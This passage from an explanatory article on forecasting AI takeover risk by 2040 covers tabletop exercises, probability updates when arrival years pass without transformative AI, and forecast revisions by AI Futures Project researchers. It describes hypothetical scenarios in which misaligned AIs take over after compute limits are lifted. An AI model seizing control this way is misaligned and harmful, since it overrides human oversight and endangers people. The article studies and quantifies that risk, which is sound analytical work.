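In roughly two of those exercises, however, governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Few people could work with advanced AI, so alignment research made little progress for several years. A new US administration then removed the limits, companies raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. The slowdown in these exercises delayed the risk but did little to reduce it.

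The exercises are weak evidence about how likely takeover is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. They are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail. This failure seems realistic, since a ten-year deal would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

Kokotajlo worries most that regulators would approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly thought it was safe. He thinks this is most likely early in the deal, before they have much experience, so part of the 15% should fall before 2040.

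Axios' *First look* notes that a gridlocked Congress and tension with China are among the political obstacles to starting at all. Kokotajlo told Axios it was still worth recommending what would actually be good, even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

### Years that pass without arrival

The risk by 2040 also falls if years pass without transformative AI arriving. Suppose none has arrived by the end of 2030 in the four-period example. The forecaster can rule out the first period, which had a 20% chance, and divide the other probabilities by the remaining 80%. The chance of arrival rises from 20% to 25% for 2031–35, from 15% to 18.75% for 2036–40, and from 45% to 56.25% for after 2040.

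The later periods contributed 5.1 and 1.2 points to the risk by 2040, so the new figure is (5.1 + 1.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 7.9%. The calculation continues in the table.

| No arrival by the end of | Chance of arrival by 2040 | Risk by 2040 | Risk ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55% | 13.9% | 21.5% |
| 2030 | 44% | 7.9% | 16.9% |
| 2035 | 25% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| 2040 | 0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |

The risk of a takeover at any time falls more slowly than the risk by 2040, and it falls only because this forecaster thinks late arrival is less dangerous. If q were 21.5% for every arrival date, the risk at any time would stay at 21.5% however many years passed, while the risk by 2040 would still fall from 9.0% to 6.2% by the end of 2030.

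A lower figure in 2030 would be consistent with the original 13.9%. The forecaster gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by then, which would lower the risk to 7.9%, and a 20% chance that it would, which would raise the risk to 38%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 7.9% + 0.2 × 38%, or 13.9%. Several years without transformative AI wouldn't prove that the warnings were exaggerated, though people may take them that way, because the forecaster already considered this the most likely outcome.

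An estimate for "the next ten years" falls less, because its end date moves later each year. In this example it falls from 10.3% at the end of 2026, when the ten years run to 2036, to 7.9% at the end of 2030, when they run to 2040. Treating the two figures as if they covered the same years would understate how much the forecast has changed.

According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, another year of data should usually narrow the range of likely arrival dates. But if progress looks slower than expected, the range may widen, because the remaining probability spreads over more years. Computing power and the number of human researchers should also grow more slowly in the distant future, which stretches the later part of the range.

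### When quiet years should change q

The calculation above keeps q at 30% for arrival in 2031–35. That is correct if the forecaster has learned only that AI did not arrive by 2030, because the 30% estimate already assumed this. Lowering it further because progress was slow would count the same evidence twice.

By the end of 2030, however, the forecaster would also know how people had used the time. Suppose the original 30% was an average of two equally likely cases, 20% if preparation went well and 40% if it went badly, and the 20% for 2036–40 was likewise an average of 10% and 30%. If preparation has gone well by the end of 2030, the risk by 2040 is about 5.0%. If preparation has gone badly, the risk is about 10.8%. The 7.9% is the average of the two, so it applies only if the forecaster doesn't know how preparation has gone.

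The reason for the delay also matters. Slow progress would suggest a slower takeoff and a longer lag, but a treaty that held back nearly ready AI would not. AI could arrive very soon after such a treaty ended, so dividing the old probabilities by 80% would then give the wrong dates.

### How forecasts moved between 2025 and 2026

Forecasters usually revise their dates long before those dates arrive. When the AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly higher milestone than an automated coder, was 2030. By the end of that year, his median for an automated coder was early 2032. In April 2026 he moved it earlier, to mid-2030, and in November he expected an AI that could replace human researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the April update.

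The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April change. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept up the fast growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also now thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one year, rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change was a judgement about one model, and it would have moved his forecast earlier even if the trend had stayed the same.

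By August the forecasters preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them u times as fast, the simple version of the method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time to an automated coder is then

doubling time × log₂((u at automated coder − 1) ÷ (u now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2 in August 2026, that it would be 20 with an automated coder, and that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. On those estimates, the automated coder would arrive after 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, around May 2028. If the speed-up in August 2026 was really only 1.2, it would take 33 months, until the spring of 2029. A METR study had found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

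Kokotajlo became more confident because this method gave dates similar to those from a method based on task lengths and another based on company revenue. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing. The project did not make clear until August that its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so part of any difference between the April and August forecasts could come from a change in the question rather than new evidence.

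Between July and October 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system also moved earlier, from October 2032 to November 2030. When arrival is expected this early, a change of about two years has little effect on the chance that a takeover would be complete by 2040. With an average lag of four years, 94% of takeovers would be complete by the end of 2040 if AI arrived at the start of 2030, and 89% if it arrived at the start of 2032. Moving arrival from the start of 2036 to the start of 2038 would lower the share from 71% to 53%. A two-year revision should therefore change the 2040 figure far more for someone like Ord, whose median is 2038, than for Kokotajlo.

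### Evidence that changes the danger as well

Evidence that transformative AI will arrive sooner can also change how dangerous it seems. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for example, predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the limit would be closer to hours or days.

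This is a reason to expect automated programmers sooner. It may also be a reason to raise q, because much alignment research is hard to check. If AI speeds up programming more than alignment research, companies could reach dangerous capabilities before they can tell whether their safety methods work.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In August Lifland and colleagues changed their model to include the time needed to train new AI before a software improvement takes effect. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, even though their expected arrival dates moved slightly earlier. Halstead also thinks poor alignment and poor judgement might be what holds back an automated coder. If so, companies couldn't rely on AI to write all their code until it had become more trustworthy, so the arrival of an automated coder would be partly good news about alignment.

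The effect of new evidence on the forecast depends on how much it changes the expected dates and how much it changes the estimated danger. When the forecaster in the four-period example moved 20 points of probability to earlier dates, the risk by 2040 rose from 13.9% to 20.9%. If the same evidence also raised the estimated danger at every date by a fifth, the risk would be 25.1%. If it lowered the estimated danger by a fifth, the risk would be 16.7%. The estimated danger would have to fall by about a third to cancel the effect of the earlier dates.
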